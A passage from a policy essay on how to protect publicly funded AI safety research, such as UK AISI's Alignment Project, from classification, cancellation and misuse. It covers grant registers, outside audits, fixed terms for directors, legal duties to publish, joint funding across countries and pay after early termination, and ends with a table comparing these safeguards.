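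### Registers of grants and refusals

UK AISI advertised the Alignment Project on a public government website for grants. Recipients agree that DSIT may publish their contracts with confidential parts removed, so the department could create a full register of its grants without asking them again. The most useful entries would be details that press releases leave out, such as limits on publication, changes to the scope of the work and the names of bodies that later received the software.

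Rejected proposals are more sensitive, because applicants may not want rivals to see their ideas. For these, the funder could publish only the subject, the intended users and the main reason for rejection.

Suppose 40 of the Alignment Project's roughly 800 applications had proposed tools for courts or auditors. The fund chose 60 projects, or 7.5% of applications. If the 40 proposals had the same success rate, about three would be expected to win, and the chance of none winning would be about 4%. If none did win, an auditor would have good reason to read the files, although the result would not prove bias, since the 40 proposals might have been weaker.

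### Audits of the funder

Under DSIT's contract, the NAO can audit how a recipient used its grant at any time until seven years after the agreement ends. This is a check on researchers, but to check the funder, the NAO would have to examine how UK AISI chose its projects and what happened to the results.

The UK's National Audit Office can examine whether departments give value for money, but by law it may not question the merits of their policy objectives. It could therefore ask whether UK AISI applied its five selection criteria fairly, but could not object that a minister had given the institute a mandate that omitted public accountability.

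The Government Accountability Office (GAO) could examine AI Forge for Congress, but its findings would depend heavily on the standard it used. The Pentagon is developing auditable measures meant to show whether its own laboratories and research centres achieve "mission-relevant results", according to a statement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. If auditors judged AI Forge that way, the programme could receive the highest rating without ever helping a court. Congress could avoid this by asking the GAO a more specific question, such as whether anyone outside the executive branch has used the results.

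### Directors and duties to publish

The American testing centre lost two directors between April and July 2026. A fixed term could protect a director who publishes an unwelcome report, but only if the law also limits dismissal. James Comey had a ten-year term as director of the FBI, but Trump dismissed him in 2017, less than four years into it. A government still needs some way to remove a director who is incompetent or dishonest, so the law should list acceptable grounds for dismissal and require the government to give its reasons to the legislature.

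If the law required testers to publish their results, publication would depend less on one person's courage. The law might give testers 90 days to release a summary of each test and require them to tell a legislative committee whenever they withheld one. Under such a law, the officials who told CAISI to pause its reports would have needed an exemption or a new law. Funders could also be required to publish their selection rules. In the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for Executive Order 14409, Liu asks NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to AI models, because without those criteria nobody can properly assess who qualifies.

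Writing these duties into law makes them harder to remove. When the Trump administration tried to cap four agencies' payments for university overheads at 15%, judges blocked the caps and Congress temporarily barred them, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Trump officials plan to shift more research funding to individual scientists*. NSDD-189, by contrast, is only presidential policy, so any president could withdraw it. Forethought sees the same weakness in the Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons.

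### Funding from several countries

Public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia support the Alignment Project, so if one government loses interest in a subject, the others can keep paying for it. This gives limited protection if each project has only one public funder, because a team that relies on Britain's DSIT loses its money when DSIT withdraws. If three governments each paid a third of every grant, a team would lose only a third of its grant when one of them left.

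Canada's contribution is far too small to replace Britain's. Joint funding could also make publication harder, since a team might have to satisfy whichever government had the strictest rules. All three countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so their security agencies are likely to have similar interests. A partner outside the alliance, or a civilian research council, would be a more independent check.

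### Three ways a project can go wrong

A government can classify a project, a new government can cancel it, or someone can use the results for a purpose the researchers never intended. Recent American cases show that a cancellation can do damage even when courts reverse it. The Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard. Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On* reports that Harvard won in court, and that a judge in a separate California case ordered the government to restore hundreds of grants, but months of conflict had already slowed or stalled research. The administration has also redirected money to its own interests, such as vaccine injuries, according to *Vaccine Injuries, 5G Harms and More* (Quinn, 2026).

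A contract can reduce the harm to researchers when funding ends early. If DARPA ends a university programme early, it may keep paying doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers for up to two semesters. DSIT accepts no liability for the cost of ending researchers' employment. Grants could also move with researchers, which would help staff at a university in Harvard's position. Higher Ed Dive reports that the White House favours this, but the AI Security Institute ends a grant if the lead researcher changes university.

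The table gives a judgement of how far each safeguard would help.

| Safeguard | Classification | Change of government | Use outside the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default right to publish | Helps until officials classify the work | Helps while the contract lasts | No help |
| Ban on certain uses | No help | Little help | Some help, but hard to enforce |
| Open release | Protects work already public | Protects work already public | No help, since anyone can use it |
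| Register of grants and refusals | Can show that a project existed | Shows which subjects lost money | Helps if it names later users |
| Outside audit | Helps if auditors have clearance | Can expose unfair cancellations | Can find misuse afterwards |
| Fixed term for the director | No help | Helps if the law limits dismissal | No help |
| Legal duty to publish | Some help, with exceptions for secrets | Helps until the legislature repeals it | Little help |
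| Joint funding | Little help among allies | Helps if countries share each grant | No help |
| Pay after early termination | Keeps staff for a while | Keeps staff for a while | No help |

No grant clause can stop a government from using its legal power to classify research. A contract can at most require officials to follow the formal procedure and support the team while it appeals. It also can't stop a legislature from changing the law or make a minister fund another round. UK AISI dropped the Alignment Project's second round without having to break any agreement with its researchers.

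Misuse is hard to prevent once the ideas are public. A security agency that wants surveillance software can read the papers and write its own, without using the researchers' code or being bound by its licence.

A contract between a funder and a university also cannot force a third party to release its files, so the court in the benefits case would still need a law requiring the ministry to hand over its records.
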